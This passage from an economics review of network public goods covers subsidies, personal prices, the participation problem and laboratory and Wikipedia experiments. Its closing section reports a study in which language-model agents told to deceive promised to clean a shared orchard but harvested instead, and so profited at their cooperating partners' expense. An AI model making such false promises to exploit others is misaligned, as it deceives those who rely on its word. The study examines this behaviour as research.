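| **Line, after the transfer** | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 13 |

On the line, Ana and Ben cannot undo the transfer by adjusting their donations. If Ana gave €2 more and Ben €2 less, Chloe would lose €2 from Ben and receive nothing from Ana. She therefore donates more, which leads Ben to cut back further. Total donations rise by €1, but the sum of payoffs falls from 272 to 267.5. Although Ben gave the money to Ana, his payoff rises from 144 to 169 and hers falls from 64 to about 56.

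Neutrality holds only for a narrow class of networks. According to Bervoets and Makihara's summary of Allouch's 2015 theorem, all contributors must be linked to each other, and every non-contributor must be linked to all of them or to none. Large networks may still come close to neutrality. Allouch (2017) derives an index of how much redistribution among contributors affects welfare, and this index vanishes for large groups with a particular segregated pattern of links.

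### Shifting gains instead of income

Cheng and colleagues analyse an intervention, which they call "money redistribution", that replaces player i's benefit fᵢ(kᵢ) with fᵢ(kᵢ + δᵢt), where t is a small number and δᵢ sets the size and direction of her shift. The player either loses some gain or receives extra, as if someone outside the game had done useful work for her. Her costs stay the same, and the shifts need not add up to zero. The intervention is not a transfer of income, because a gift of money would only add to a player's payoff in this model and leave all efforts unchanged.

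To find the effect on payoffs, start from the equilibrium condition for a player whose effort is between its minimum and maximum:

fᵢ′(kᵢ + δᵢt) = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

As t increases from zero, let eᵢ be the rate at which her effort changes and gᵢ the rate at which her gain changes, including the shift. Since gain is the weighted sum of efforts plus the shift, g = We + δ. Differentiating the equilibrium condition gives

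fᵢ″gᵢ = cᵢ″eᵢ

This holds if gᵢ = cᵢ″hᵢ and eᵢ = fᵢ″hᵢ for some number hᵢ. Substituting both into g = We + δ gives an equation for all the h's at once:

[diag(c″) − W diag(f″)] h = δ

Here diag(c″) is a table with the players' values of c″ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A player's payoff changes at the rate fᵢ′gᵢ − cᵢ′eᵢ. Because her marginal benefit equals her marginal cost, this is fᵢ′(gᵢ − eᵢ), or fᵢ′(cᵢ″ − fᵢ″)hᵢ. Solving for h gives Theorem 4.1 of Cheng and colleagues:

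u′ = diag(f′) diag(c″ − f″) [diag(c″) − W diag(f″)]⁻¹ δ

If benefits are linear, f″ is zero and the formula reduces to u′ = diag(f′)δ. Nobody changes her effort, so each player gets just the value of her own shift. If costs are linear, c″ is zero and the formula becomes u′ = diag(f′)W⁻¹δ. Every player then adjusts her effort to return to her target gain, and W⁻¹ accounts for how these adjustments affect the others.

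Suppose Ana and Ben each gain half a unit from a unit of the other's effort, and only Ana receives a shift. The table gives the change in each payoff per unit of shift, as a multiple of the player's marginal benefit:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear benefits, rising costs** | 1 | 0 |
| **Marginal cost rises as fast as marginal benefit falls** | 1.07 | −0.27 |
| **Flattening benefits, constant unit costs** | 1.33 | −0.67 |

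Ana works less when she gets outside help, so Ben has to work more, which lets Ana cut back again. A grant that pays for work useful mainly to one participant can therefore harm the others.

Cheng and colleagues also give the condition for nobody to lose, which is that no hᵢ is negative. It follows, though they do not say so, that taking gain from one player to give it to another always leaves somebody worse off, unless some players' efforts harm others. When all influences are positive or zero, so is every entry of the table in square brackets, and therefore if no hᵢ is negative, no δᵢ can be either. The theorem assumes that everyone contributes at least a little, so it does not cover players who free-ride completely.

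### Whom to subsidise

A subsidy or a higher income raises what Bervoets and Makihara call a player's needs, meaning the amount she would contribute if she were alone. They ask how this changes total contributions when best responses are linear. Let zᵢ be the change in the total per unit of extra need for player i, and let gⱼᵢ be the amount of player j's work that one unit of player i's work displaces. As long as the set of contributors stays the same,

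zᵢ = 1 − (the sum of gⱼᵢzⱼ over all contributors j)

The 1 is the direct effect. Each neighbour who benefits then needs to do less herself, and the sum measures how much this reduces the total.

In the line of three donors, each euro from a neighbour displaces half a euro. The equations give z = 1 for Ana and Chloe and z = 0 for Ben. If a subsidy raises Ben's needs by €1, he gives €2 more and each of his neighbours gives €1 less, so the total does not change. Bervoets and Makihara call such a player neutral. This explains why moving €2 from Ben to Ana raised the total by €1. The transfer lowered his needs by €1, which had no effect on the total, and raised hers by €1, which increased the total by the same amount.

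A planner can increase total contributions by raising a contributor's needs, but raising a free-rider's needs until she starts contributing reduces the total. Bervoets and Makihara prove this for networks where players differ only in their positions and links run both ways, provided no other player switches between contributing and free-riding. For example, in a star with three leaves where each unit of work displaces half a unit of a neighbour's, the leaves contribute 1 each and the centre contributes nothing. If a subsidy raises the centre's needs from 1 to 1.6, she contributes 0.4, but each leaf cuts back to 0.8, so the total falls from 3 to 2.8.

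Although total contributions fall, each leaf still has a gain of 1 and the centre's gain rises from 1.5 to 1.6, so the group gets at least the same benefit for less work. Total contributions are a poor target for a planner when one player's work reaches many others.

If players also differ in their needs, even subsidising a contributor can lower the total. In one six-player example from Bervoets and Makihara, a player who contributes 0.2 has a z of −2, so raising her needs by 0.01 reduces the total from 1.6 to 1.58. A planner who does not know the network could not tell her from a contributor with a z of 2.

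Players may also change their links in response to a subsidy. Allmis and Merlino, whose players have different tastes for two public goods, look for the subsidies that give the highest welfare in a large population, assuming that play reaches the best available equilibrium. The answer depends on the budget:

- With a small budget, the planner should subsidise the existing large contributors, because it cannot make anyone else worth linking to.
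- A larger budget may go to a player to whom nobody links yet, if many others have similar tastes.
- With a large enough budget, a single player with roughly average tastes should receive all of it and become the only one to whom others link.

Allmis and Merlino apply this to research funding. Small grants should go to specialists who are already productive, and large ones to a scientist with average interests, even if she is not yet among the most productive.

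Kinateder and Merlino reach a similar conclusion about income transfers. In one of their examples, four players have 44 units of income between them, a link costs 2, and the poorest player values the public good most. Without transfers, the sum of payoffs is about 28.4. Moving income to one of the richest players, so that everyone else links only to her, raises the sum to 38.5. Moving it to the poorest player raises the sum to 43.1, because she spends 80% of her income on the public good. She would have been easy to overlook, since she initially contributed less than a fifth as much as each of the two main contributors.

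Even the best transfers fall short of the optimum, because the recipient keeps too much for private use. Kinateder and Merlino show that a planner can reach the optimum by lowering the price of the public good for this one contributor and funding the discount with fixed taxes on everyone. The planner must therefore be able to tax people who use the public good without contributing to it.

### Personal prices

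Lindahl prices, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, charge each person a different price per unit of a public good, chosen so that everybody wants the same amount. In the first worked example, ten identical players each had a benefit of 2√k from k units, and a unit cost 1. If each pays 0.1 per unit, each wants more until her marginal benefit, 1/√k, falls to 0.1. All ten want 100 units, which is the optimum, and their payments cover the cost. If one player has twice the benefit of the others, she should pay 2/11 per unit and the others 1/11, so that they all want 121 units.

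Elliott and Golub extend this idea to a network in which players exchange effort. Suppose Ana and Ben run separate software projects and have already done all the work that is worthwhile for themselves. If Ana does a extra units of work for Ben and he does b for her, their payoffs are

Ana: 16√b − a, Ben: 2√a − b

Neither would do any extra work on their own. If they agree that Ana does four units for each of Ben's, Ana's payoff is 16√b − 4b, which is highest at b = 4, and Ben's is 2√a − a/4, which is highest at a = 16. Both therefore want Ana to do 16 units and Ben to do 4, so this is a Lindahl outcome.

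The general condition uses the weights from their test for efficiency, arranged in a table B. At the agreed efforts, Ana's weight on Ben's work is 4, meaning that she would give 4 units for one of his, and his weight on hers is a quarter. Elliott and Golub prove that a list of efforts a, not all zero, is a Lindahl outcome exactly when

B(a)a = a

In the example, 4 × 4 = 16 for Ana and ¼ × 16 = 4 for Ben. The equation holds because each player trades effort until the prices match her own valuations, and her budget must balance. What she gives therefore equals what she receives, valued at the rates she is willing to trade at.

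This equation also defines eigenvector centrality, a measure of importance in a network. A player's score is proportional to the sum of her neighbours' scores, each weighted by the strength of the link, so strong links to central players make her central too. Here the links measure the benefits a player receives, so Ana does more because Ben's work matters so much to her, not because hers is especially useful to him. In one of Elliott and Golub's examples, three team members choose a recruit, and all of them prefer someone who helps the colleague on whom the other two rely, because that help leads the colleague to do more for everyone.

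A Lindahl outcome is Pareto efficient, but the sum of payoffs can still be far below its maximum. Ana gets 16 and Ben gets 4, for a total of 20. The sum would reach 65 if Ben did 64 units and Ana did 1, but Ben would then lose 62, and Ana would have to compensate him with money.

Exchanging work also requires benefits to flow in a cycle. In a one-way chain of software, the maintainer of the most basic library gains nothing from the others' code, so they have no work to offer her in return. A player who provides only small benefits can therefore be essential. In Elliott and Golub's four-player example, the player who provides the smallest benefits is part of every cycle, so no agreement could make everyone better off without her.

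They also describe a bargaining game where players take turns proposing the ratios in which everyone should contribute, and anyone can veto a proposal. In the game's efficient equilibria, players immediately agree on a Lindahl outcome. But the players must know each other's preferences and be bound by their agreement.

Neither condition is easy to meet. As Musgrave described, people who expect to pay have a reason to hide their preferences, and those who hope for a contributor's subsidy have a reason to exaggerate theirs. *Local public good provisioning in networks* (2012) addresses the first difficulty with implementation theory, which designs the rules of a game so that its equilibria are the outcomes a planner wants. Players send messages about the efforts they want, and the game is meant to reach the welfare optimum without requiring them to disclose their private tastes.

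### Leaving the scheme and keeping the benefit

Even a scheme with the right prices needs people to join, but players can stay out and free-ride on the members. Economists call this the participation problem, which Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato studied in papers published in 1999 and 2010. According to *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (Angulo, 2026), such models explain why a public good may not exist even when it would be worth more than it costs.

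A scheme can unravel quickly, as the example of ten identical players shows. Suppose each player first decides whether to join, and the members then choose the total effort that is best for the group and share it equally. With m members, the total is m², so each member contributes m. A member's payoff is 2m − m = m, while an outsider's is 2m.

| Members | Total effort | Member's payoff | Her payoff if she leaves |
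|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Members have a reason to leave until only two remain. The scheme then provides 4 units instead of 100. That is still more than the single unit the players would supply without the scheme, and the sum of payoffs rises from 19 to 36, but most of the possible benefit is lost.

A member would lose more by leaving if the remaining members then stopped providing the good. An assurance contract applies this principle by collecting pledges only if enough people sign.

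### Dividing the bill for a connected system

Angulo studies a participation problem in which a member's position in a network determines how much damage her exit would do. His main example is a group of organisations that run emergency radio relays after an earthquake. Each player is either active or inactive. The output is the number of relays in the largest connected group of active relays, and each unit is worth b to every player, active or not. The active players must split a fixed operating cost C.

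A member's withdrawal responsibility, r, is how much less the system produces without her. She will pay at most br, because at any higher charge she would be better off switching off her relay and using what remains of the system. A group can therefore cover a bill of at most b times the sum of its members' responsibilities.

Suppose eight players are active and b is 1. If their relays form a cycle, any one of them can leave and the other seven will still be connected, so each player will pay at most 1. On a path, if the third relay leaves, two relays are cut off from the other five and output falls from 8 to 5, so its operator will pay up to 3. In a star, losing the hub disconnects all the other relays from one another, but only one player operates the hub.

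| Arrangement | Output lost if each member leaves | Largest bill | Average output after one random exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cycle** | 1 for every member | 8 | 7 |
| **Star** | 7 for the hub, 1 for each of the others | 14 | 6.25 |
| **Path** | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 5.5 |

The last two columns show the same quantity in two ways. A member is willing to pay as much as the group would lose if she left, so members have little reason to pay for a network that survives departures well. Angulo proves that among connected groups of five or more, the path can cover the largest bill and also loses the most output, on average, when a random member leaves. A backup route that protects a network from failures can also make it harder to finance. Angulo does not recommend building fragile systems, and his comparison covers only a single random exit.

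Even on a path, members can finance far less than the system is worth. Each of the eight players gets a benefit of 8, so the gross social benefit, before subtracting the bill, is 64. The members can finance at most 20 of this, or 31%. With 100 members, the limit is 2,550 out of 10,000. On a long path of N relays, the loss from an exit ranges from 1 at the ends to about N/2 in the middle and averages about N/4. Summed over N members, this is about N²/4, a quarter of the gross benefit of N². No other connected network of five or more members does better, and on a cycle of 100 the share is only 1%.

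The gap arises because each member considers only her own loss when deciding whether to stay. If the fourth relay on the path shuts down, its operator loses 4 units of benefit, but the eight players together lose 32. The total benefit when everyone takes part is 64, so full participation is best if the bill is 30, but no division of that bill would persuade all eight to stay.

The network also limits who can avoid paying. A member can pay nothing if the others will cover the whole bill, and otherwise must pay at least the part they won't cover. With a bill of 8, every member of the cycle must pay exactly 1, but on the path the group could exempt any one member. If the path's bill rises to 17, each of the two middle members must pay at least 1, because the others will cover only 16.

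A volunteer group might be reluctant to charge its most important members the most, especially if those members already do much of the work. Angulo shows that if members with higher withdrawal responsibility may not pay more than those with lower responsibility, the path's capacity falls from 20 to 8, which is also the cycle's capacity.

These limits apply to the cost of keeping a system running. A finished code library remains available after its author leaves, so users lose only her future maintenance. Threatening to leave therefore gives her much less influence than a relay operator has. Community broadband is a closer match. Angulo cites guifi.net, whose participants build and operate a shared network and divide some of its costs.

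The results also require an institution to commit, before anyone decides whether to take part, to rules for dividing the bill within every possible group of active players. If a group leaves some players out, the rules may need to include a charge that deters them from joining. If an outsider joined anyway, the members might prefer to renegotiate, so the charge may not be credible. Angulo's theorem shows that suitable rules exist, but not that a group will choose them. If the bill is more than one player's benefit from running a relay alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody is active.

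The one-quarter limit also depends on each member expecting the others to stay if she leaves. Suppose the path of eight has a bill of 20 and a middle relay shuts down. Under Angulo's rule, the remaining members would cover a bill of only 4, so more of them would want to leave. If every member expected any exit to shut down the whole system, each would pay up to 8, and together they could finance the full 64.

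Angulo lists several ways to relax the limit: charging people who benefit without taking part, enforcing payment after someone leaves, making some of the benefits excludable, or bringing in outside money. Quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up individual donations according to a formula, is an example of the last. For the path of eight with a bill of 30, an outside contribution of 10 would be enough to keep every relay running.

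## Controlled experiments in laboratories and on live platforms

The remedies above assume that players respond to each other as their payoffs dictate. Controlled experiments can test whether real people do.

### The linear game on a network

Most experimenters use a simpler payoff than the theorists do. In a set of web experiments by Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, each player received 10 points per round and decided how many to contribute. Every point she contributed was worth 0.4 points to her and 0.4 to each of her neighbours. In the notation used so far,

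uᵢ = 10 − xᵢ + 0.4kᵢ

where the gain kᵢ is her own contribution plus those of her neighbours. Everyone had five neighbours, so a contributed point cost its owner 1 and produced 2.4 in total. If all players contributed everything, each earned 24 points per round. If nobody contributed, each earned 10. A player who contributed nothing while her neighbours contributed everything earned 30.

The benefit in this game does not level off as contributions rise. A player who cares only about her points should contribute nothing, whatever her neighbours do, so efforts are not strategic substitutes, unlike in the local public goods model. If players do react to their neighbours, their reason must be something other than the payoffs, such as a sense of fairness.

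Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. This suggests that tightly knit networks should sustain higher contributions, because a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours and might reinforce one another's generosity. Generosity might also spread from neighbour to neighbour, reaching people several links away.

Suri and Watts tested both ideas in 113 experiments over six months, using a panel of 152 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each network game had 24 players and ten rounds of 30 to 45 seconds. After each round, players saw their own contribution, each neighbour's contribution and their own total earnings. Each session cost about $1.50 per participant. Before the main experiments, Suri and Watts ran 24 games in groups of four and obtained contributions very similar to those in an earlier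 laboratory study. Halving the pay from 1 cent to half a cent per point made little difference.

The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network. Clustering is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other.

| Network | Clustering | Average number of links between two players | Games with human players only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four separate groups** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
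| **Two pairs of joined groups** | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 |
| **Ring of groups** | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 |
| **Ring with some links rewired** | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| **Random network** | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 |

Contributions fell similarly in all five networks over the ten rounds. About 70% of first-round contributions were either nothing or the full 10 points. Games that started with high contributions tended to stay high, but the starting level did not depend on the network, because players had not yet seen anyone's choices. Suri and Watts found no significant difference between the networks in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17). With only three to eight games per network, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but a large benefit from clustering is unlikely.

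An earlier experiment by Alessandra Cassar (2007) seemed to contradict this. She had groups of 18 play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and found less cooperation in a ring with rewired links than in a plain ring or a random network. Suri and Watts point out that the gap appeared in the first 20 of the 80 rounds and hardly changed afterwards. Adding up all 80 rounds made a chance difference in starting levels look like an effect of the network.

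### How far generosity spreads

In 30 more games, Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players with computer programs that contributed either 10 points or nothing in every round. They did not tell participants about the programs. In four of the networks, every human player had exactly one program as a neighbour, and in the random network nearly everyone did.

Programs that always contributed raised the human players' contributions, and programs that never contributed lowered them. This showed that people were conditional cooperators, but clustering made no consistent difference to the size of the effect. Players who shared a neighbour and were linked to each other made more similar contributions than players without such links. This similarity applied to low contributions as well as high ones, so the two effects cancelled out.

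To test whether generosity spreads beyond direct neighbours, Suri and Watts ran 20 games in which the four generous programs formed two neighbouring pairs. Some people now had two programs as neighbours, while others had none but were two links away. The people two links away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without programs, so cooperation spread only to direct neighbours.

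People with two generous neighbours contributed more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free-ride. The payoffs can't explain this pattern, since the reward for keeping a point was the same in every case. The games compared were played weeks apart, but Suri and Watts checked that contributions had not drifted down between them. People who had played up to 40 games contributed about as much as newcomers.

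James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis reported that cooperation spreads over three degrees of separation. They reanalysed an experiment in which players joined a new group of four every round, so part of the "distance" in their data is the time between a player's earlier and later choices. Suri and Watts later kept the links fixed and found that generosity can persist over time without passing along a chain of people. It would be hard to tell from platform records whether cooperation spreads from person to person because, as *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* explains, people also choose contacts who resemble them, which looks much like influence in observational data.

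The result suggests that an organisation paying four maintainers to set an example should spread them across a community so that as many people as possible work directly with one of them. Suri and Watts calculated that, when the generous programs were spread out, each extra point they contributed led the 20 human players to contribute between 0.80 extra points, in the ring with rewired links, and 1.38, in the plain ring of groups. Even 0.80 is worthwhile for the group as a whole, since every contributed point produces 2.4.

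A ten-round game lasted only about five minutes, and players could not leave, choose other neighbours or build a reputation. A generous example that fails to spread in that time might still spread in a project where people work together for years. The game can show that a link alone is not enough for generosity to spread beyond a direct neighbour.

Seeing other people's contributions may matter more than how the benefits flow. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, describe an experiment by Enrique Fatas and colleagues in which groups of four shared all benefits equally and the network determined only who saw whose contributions. Groups on a star or a complete network contributed 30% to 40% more than groups on a line or a circle. In the first two networks, at least one person sees everyone else's contribution, and everyone else sees hers. Public contribution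 records may have the same effect on a software platform at little cost.

### Do people find the predicted equilibria?

Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the local public goods model of Bramoullé and Kranton directly. They had 300 people at Utrecht University play in groups of four on the six possible connected networks. A group kept the same members and positions for at least 20 rounds on each network, and everyone saw all contributions and payoffs after each round. Players could contribute any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and their payoff was

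uᵢ = 72.13 ln(1 + kᵢ) − 36.07xᵢ

With these numbers, each player's target was a gain of 1, as in the earlier examples.

The table shows the share of rounds in which the whole group was in equilibrium, excluding the first five rounds on each network. The last column also includes groups whose contributions were within about 0.1 of an equilibrium.

| Network | Exact equilibrium | Near equilibrium |
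|---|---|---|
| **Everyone linked to everyone** | 5.4% | 16.0% |
| **Star** | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| **Square with one diagonal** | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| **Triangle with a fourth player attached** | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| **Line** | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| **Circle** | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| **All networks** | 2.4% | 5.4% |

These rates are far higher than random choices would produce, but groups were still out of equilibrium nearly all the time. Individual players did somewhat better. In 17% of decisions, a player's contribution was exactly right given what her neighbours contributed in the same round, and in 31% it was nearly right.

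Only the star, the circle and the square with one diagonal have stable equilibria. When groups on these three networks reached an exact equilibrium, it was usually a stable one. In every equilibrium reached on the star, the leaves contributed. No group reached the equilibrium in which the centre contributes for everyone, although it produces higher welfare. On the circle, no group settled on equal contributions of a third each. The few equilibria they reached were specialised, with two opposite players contributing and the others free-riding. Groups stayed in an exact equilibrium for three or more rounds in only five cases, four on the star and one on the square with a diagonal, and all five equilibria were stable.

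Across the networks, people with more neighbours contributed less and earned more. In the star, the centre contributed 0.34 on average and earned 65.5 points per round, while each leaf contributed 0.56 and earned 24. Rosenkranz and Weitzel also measured willingness to take risks, using a questionnaire and a lottery, and found no clear effect on contributions.

Groups also started more generous than the model predicts. On the complete network, players earned more than 50 points each in the first round, compared with 41 in equilibrium. By the last round they earned less than 35. If all four had contributed the maximum, each would have earned about 80, so even the first round was far from the optimum. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues note that people in ordinary group experiments tend to contribute more, and more equally, than selfish players would, but on these networks the extra generosity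 faded within 20 rounds.

Extra links raised average earnings, as the model predicts for this benefit function. Players earned 34.4 points on the star, 36.8 when two of the leaves were also linked to each other, and 40 on the square with a diagonal. But most of these differences shrank in the last five rounds, when well-connected players cut their contributions and their neighbours did not make up the loss.

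### Simpler choices and less information

People come much closer to equilibrium when the choice is simpler. Charness and colleagues had groups of five play the best-shot game, in which a player earns 100 points if she or any neighbour contributes, and contributing costs 50. Players chose only whether to contribute, and they played 40 rounds, each with a new group and a new network position. The paper's experiments, which also covered games of strategic complements, had 580 participants in total.

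When players knew the whole network, each network had equilibria with both two and three contributors. Two contributors are more efficient, since the same people benefit at a lower cost. But every independent group of participants settled on the equilibrium with three. Charness and colleagues suggest that players gave up some efficiency for safety, because a mistake does less harm when there are more contributors.

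The star with three leaves shows why. If only the centre contributes, the group earns 350 points, but all four players get nothing in a round when she forgets. If the leaves contribute instead, the group earns 250 points, and a leaf who forgets loses only her own 50. Players on the star in Utrecht also moved towards having the leaves contribute, so both experiments suggest that people avoid relying on a single contributor when they can. Real software projects often do rely on one person, perhaps because newcomers find it hard to take over her work.

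In other sessions, players knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. This is closer to the position of a volunteer who knows her collaborators but not theirs. The theory predicts that players with one neighbour contribute and players with three do not. Players with two neighbours should contribute only if the better-connected network is likely, because their neighbours then tend to have more links and are less likely to contribute. Charness and colleagues found that the great majority of choices matched these predictions. Uncertainty about the network can make behaviour easier to predict because it reduces the number of equilibria.

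Uncertainty about the network can also stop people from cooperating on something that needs several contributors. In a game of strategic complements, a player who stayed out earned 50 points, while a player who joined earned 33.33 for each neighbour who also joined. Three players who were all neighbours of each other could therefore earn 66.67 each by joining together, and they did so when they were certain of the network. When there was a 5% or 20% chance that some of the links were missing, the small loss from misplaced trust was enough to push participation towards zero over the session.

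The two experiments' results differ partly because they measured equilibrium differently. In Utrecht, an exact equilibrium required four players to choose the right amounts to two decimal places in the same round. Charness and colleagues looked mainly at how often players in each position made the predicted choice, which was usually at least 90% of the time. Even if all five players are right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the group is in equilibrium in only 59% of rounds. An equilibrium may therefore describe typical behaviour in each position well even though the group is often out of equilibrium.

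### When people choose their links

van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2014), in *Competition for Status Creates Superstars*, tested the model of Galeotti and Goyal, in which players choose both links and contributions. The 320 participants played 75 rounds in fixed groups of four or eight. A unit of the public good cost 55 points and a link cost 70. Access to one, two, three or four units was worth 92, 152, 177 or 196 points, and further units added almost nothing.

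In equilibrium, one core player contributes two units and everyone else links to her. The core player earns 152 − 110 = 42 points, and each of the others earns 152 − 70 = 82. The group would do best if the core player contributed four units, since a fourth unit adds 19 points for everyone with access to it. But nobody wants to be the core player, even when that means contributing only two units. In these groups, a star formed in only about 10% of the last 25 rounds, and players earned less on average than the 42 points each could have guaranteed herself by working alone.

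In other groups, van Leeuwen and colleagues paid players 22 or 66 points for every link they received. The payment represented the rewards of status, such as prestige or better job prospects.

| Payment per link received | Group size | Share of last 25 rounds with a star | Average units from the core player of a star | Average earnings, minus the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4 | 9% | 1.8 | 33 |
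| **0** | 8 | 11% | 1.8 | 39 |
| **22** | 4 | 86% | 2.2 | 61 |
| **22** | 8 | 73% | 3.5 | 82 |
| **66** | 4 | 53% | 3.6 | 60 |
| **66** | 8 | 86% | 7.1 | 68 |

Payments gave players a reason to compete for the core position. Suppose there are four players, the payment is 66 per link, and the core player contributes three units. Each of the others earns 177 − 70 = 107. If one of them instead contributes four units and attracts the links of the two remaining players, she earns 196 − 220 + 132 = 108, slightly more than before. If the core player already contributes four units, a challenger who contributes five would earn only 56, compared with 126 for staying put. The core player can therefore keep her position by contributing four units, which is also the optimum. In most groups, several people contributed heavily at first, and then all but one gave up.

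Rewarding popularity can correct under-provision, but it can also lead people to contribute more than anyone needs. With eight players and a payment of 66, the same competition led core players to contribute about seven units on average, although the last three were worth almost nothing to anyone. Compared with no payments, a payment of 22 in a group of eight cost about 18 points per player per round and raised earnings by 43 points after deducting that cost. The larger payment cost about 57 points and raised earnings by only 29.

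The core players might have contributed more out of gratitude for the payments. To test this, van Leeuwen and colleagues imposed the links that earlier groups had formed and let new participants choose only their contributions. Core players received the same payments but could no longer lose their positions. They contributed 2 units in groups of four and 2.9 in groups of eight, compared with 3.6 and 7.1 in the earlier groups. Most of the extra contributions therefore came from competition for links.

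Larger groups also led to more contributions when there were payments, because the winner received more links. Without payments, group size made no difference to what the core player contributed. These results may help reconcile the theory, in which adding users leaves total effort unchanged, with the evidence that contributors to the Chinese Wikipedia did less when a government block shrank their audience. Contributors who enjoy being read value an audience, but the basic model does not include this benefit.

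The paper's 2020 published version describes the status rewards as "exogenously monetarized", meaning that the experimenters set the value of a link and paid it in cash. A real maintainer may care much less about another thousand users than about the first hundred. The experiment can therefore show how competition for status works, but not how strong it is on any platform.

### Players who differ

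Theory suggests that small differences between players can determine who contributes, and some laboratory evidence suggests that they help groups organise. Rosenkranz and Weitzel describe an experiment by Jacob Goeree and colleagues in which players chose only their links. Identical players failed to form the predicted network, but players who differed came closer to an efficient network over time, probably because a difference gives everyone the same idea about who should be at the centre. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment, identical players had to compete for that position, and without payments each hoped that someone else would take it.

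People can also give more when their contributions benefit some neighbours more than others. In a local public goods game with such unequal returns, players free-rode less and contributed more steadily than when everyone benefited equally. In the low-return treatment, they contributed more than players with equal but higher returns. The efficiency of giving cannot explain this, so players may have been responding to particular people rather than to the group average.

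Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2013), in *Individual Search and Social Networks*, varied the cost of links to see what happens when online networks make other people's information easier to obtain. With cheaper links, people formed denser networks, and more people shared the work of acquiring information. Galeotti and Goyal's model predicts that a small core acquires all the information. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, such a core seldom formed in this experiment or in their own groups without payments.

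None of these experiments lets players differ in all the ways that Cheng and colleagues' model allows, so the laboratory evidence on the general model is indirect. Most of that evidence comes from games with constant costs and groups small enough for one person to supply everything.

### Awards and requests on Wikipedia

Researchers who run experiments on live platforms give up control over payoffs so that they can study real contributors. They can still randomly assign a message or an award and compare the people who received it with those who did not.

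Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an experiment on Wikipedia as a real-world example of status rewards. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) took 200 editors from the most productive 1% on the English Wikipedia and gave half of them a barnstar, an informal badge that any editor can award to another. Over the next 90 days, the editors with a barnstar did about 60% more work than the others. These editors were already committed, so the result is weak evidence about how to recruit or keep new volunteers.

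Jana Gallus's *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017) reports an experiment on 4,007 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an award. The award carried no money and appeared under a pseudonym in a community the recipients had just joined, so it could hardly help their careers. The share of editors still active in the following month was about 20% higher among recipients than in the control group. A difference remained over the next four quarters, whereas few laboratory studies follow participants for as long as a day.

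Experts can improve an article quickly but have many other uses for their time. For *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Yan Chen and colleagues emailed 3,974 academic economists and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles close to their research. Of those who answered the basic version of the email, 45% were willing to help. Mentioning that the articles were likely to cite the economist's own work, a private benefit, raised interest by about 13%. Economists whose research closely matched the recommended article later wrote longer and better comments. In the model, a good match reduces the effort of contributing and may increase the contributor's private benefit. The experiment made only one request, so it does not show whether the economists would keep contributing without another email.

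In all three experiments, the difference between treated and untreated people can differ from the change in total provision. Suppose Ana and Ben edit the same articles, and only Ana receives an award. If she works one hour more and Ben works half an hour less because she has already done the work, the experimenter observes a difference of one and a half hours, but the encyclopedia gains only half an hour. If Ana's example instead encourages Ben to do more, the comparison understates the effect. Suri and Watts's results suggest that such spillovers are mostly limited to direct collaborators, but in their game one person's work could not replace another's.

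To measure the total effect, a researcher would have to randomise whole communities, for instance by giving awards in some groups of articles and not in others. A lasting programme might still work differently from a short one, because an award that distinguishes 1% of newcomers may mean very little once everybody expects it.

### Language-model agents as players

AI systems can also be the players. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), four agents shared an orchard for 30 rounds. Each round, an agent either harvested, splitting the apples equally with the other harvesters, or cleaned up waste and received nothing. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it steady. If too much waste built up, the apples stopped growing. Each agent had a 10% chance per round of taking the opposite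 action to the one it chose.

All agents ran on the same model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or exploit others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own gain. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested ten groups of four agents. Three groups had only one kind of agent, six had three of one kind and one of another, and one had two benevolent and two deceptive agents. Each group played with and without public messages.

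| Group | Payoff per round without messages | Payoff per round with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **One deceptive agent** | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| **Three benevolent agents, each** | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **One deceptive agent** | 3.92 | 7.87 |
| **Three neutral agents, each** | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Messages helped the free-rider. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages. The group earned slightly more, but the gain went to the deceptive agent. Deceivers did worse in a two-player game, where an agent could punish its partner by withdrawing cooperation, but agents in the orchard could not stop cleaning for the deceiver without also harming everyone else. When a single benevolent or neutral agent joined three deceptive ones, it earned less than they did.

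Messages could lower payoffs even in honest groups. When one benevolent agent played with three neutral ones, their total payoff per round fell from 9.38 without messages to 8.38 with them, because the agents agreed to clean too much and left apples unpicked.

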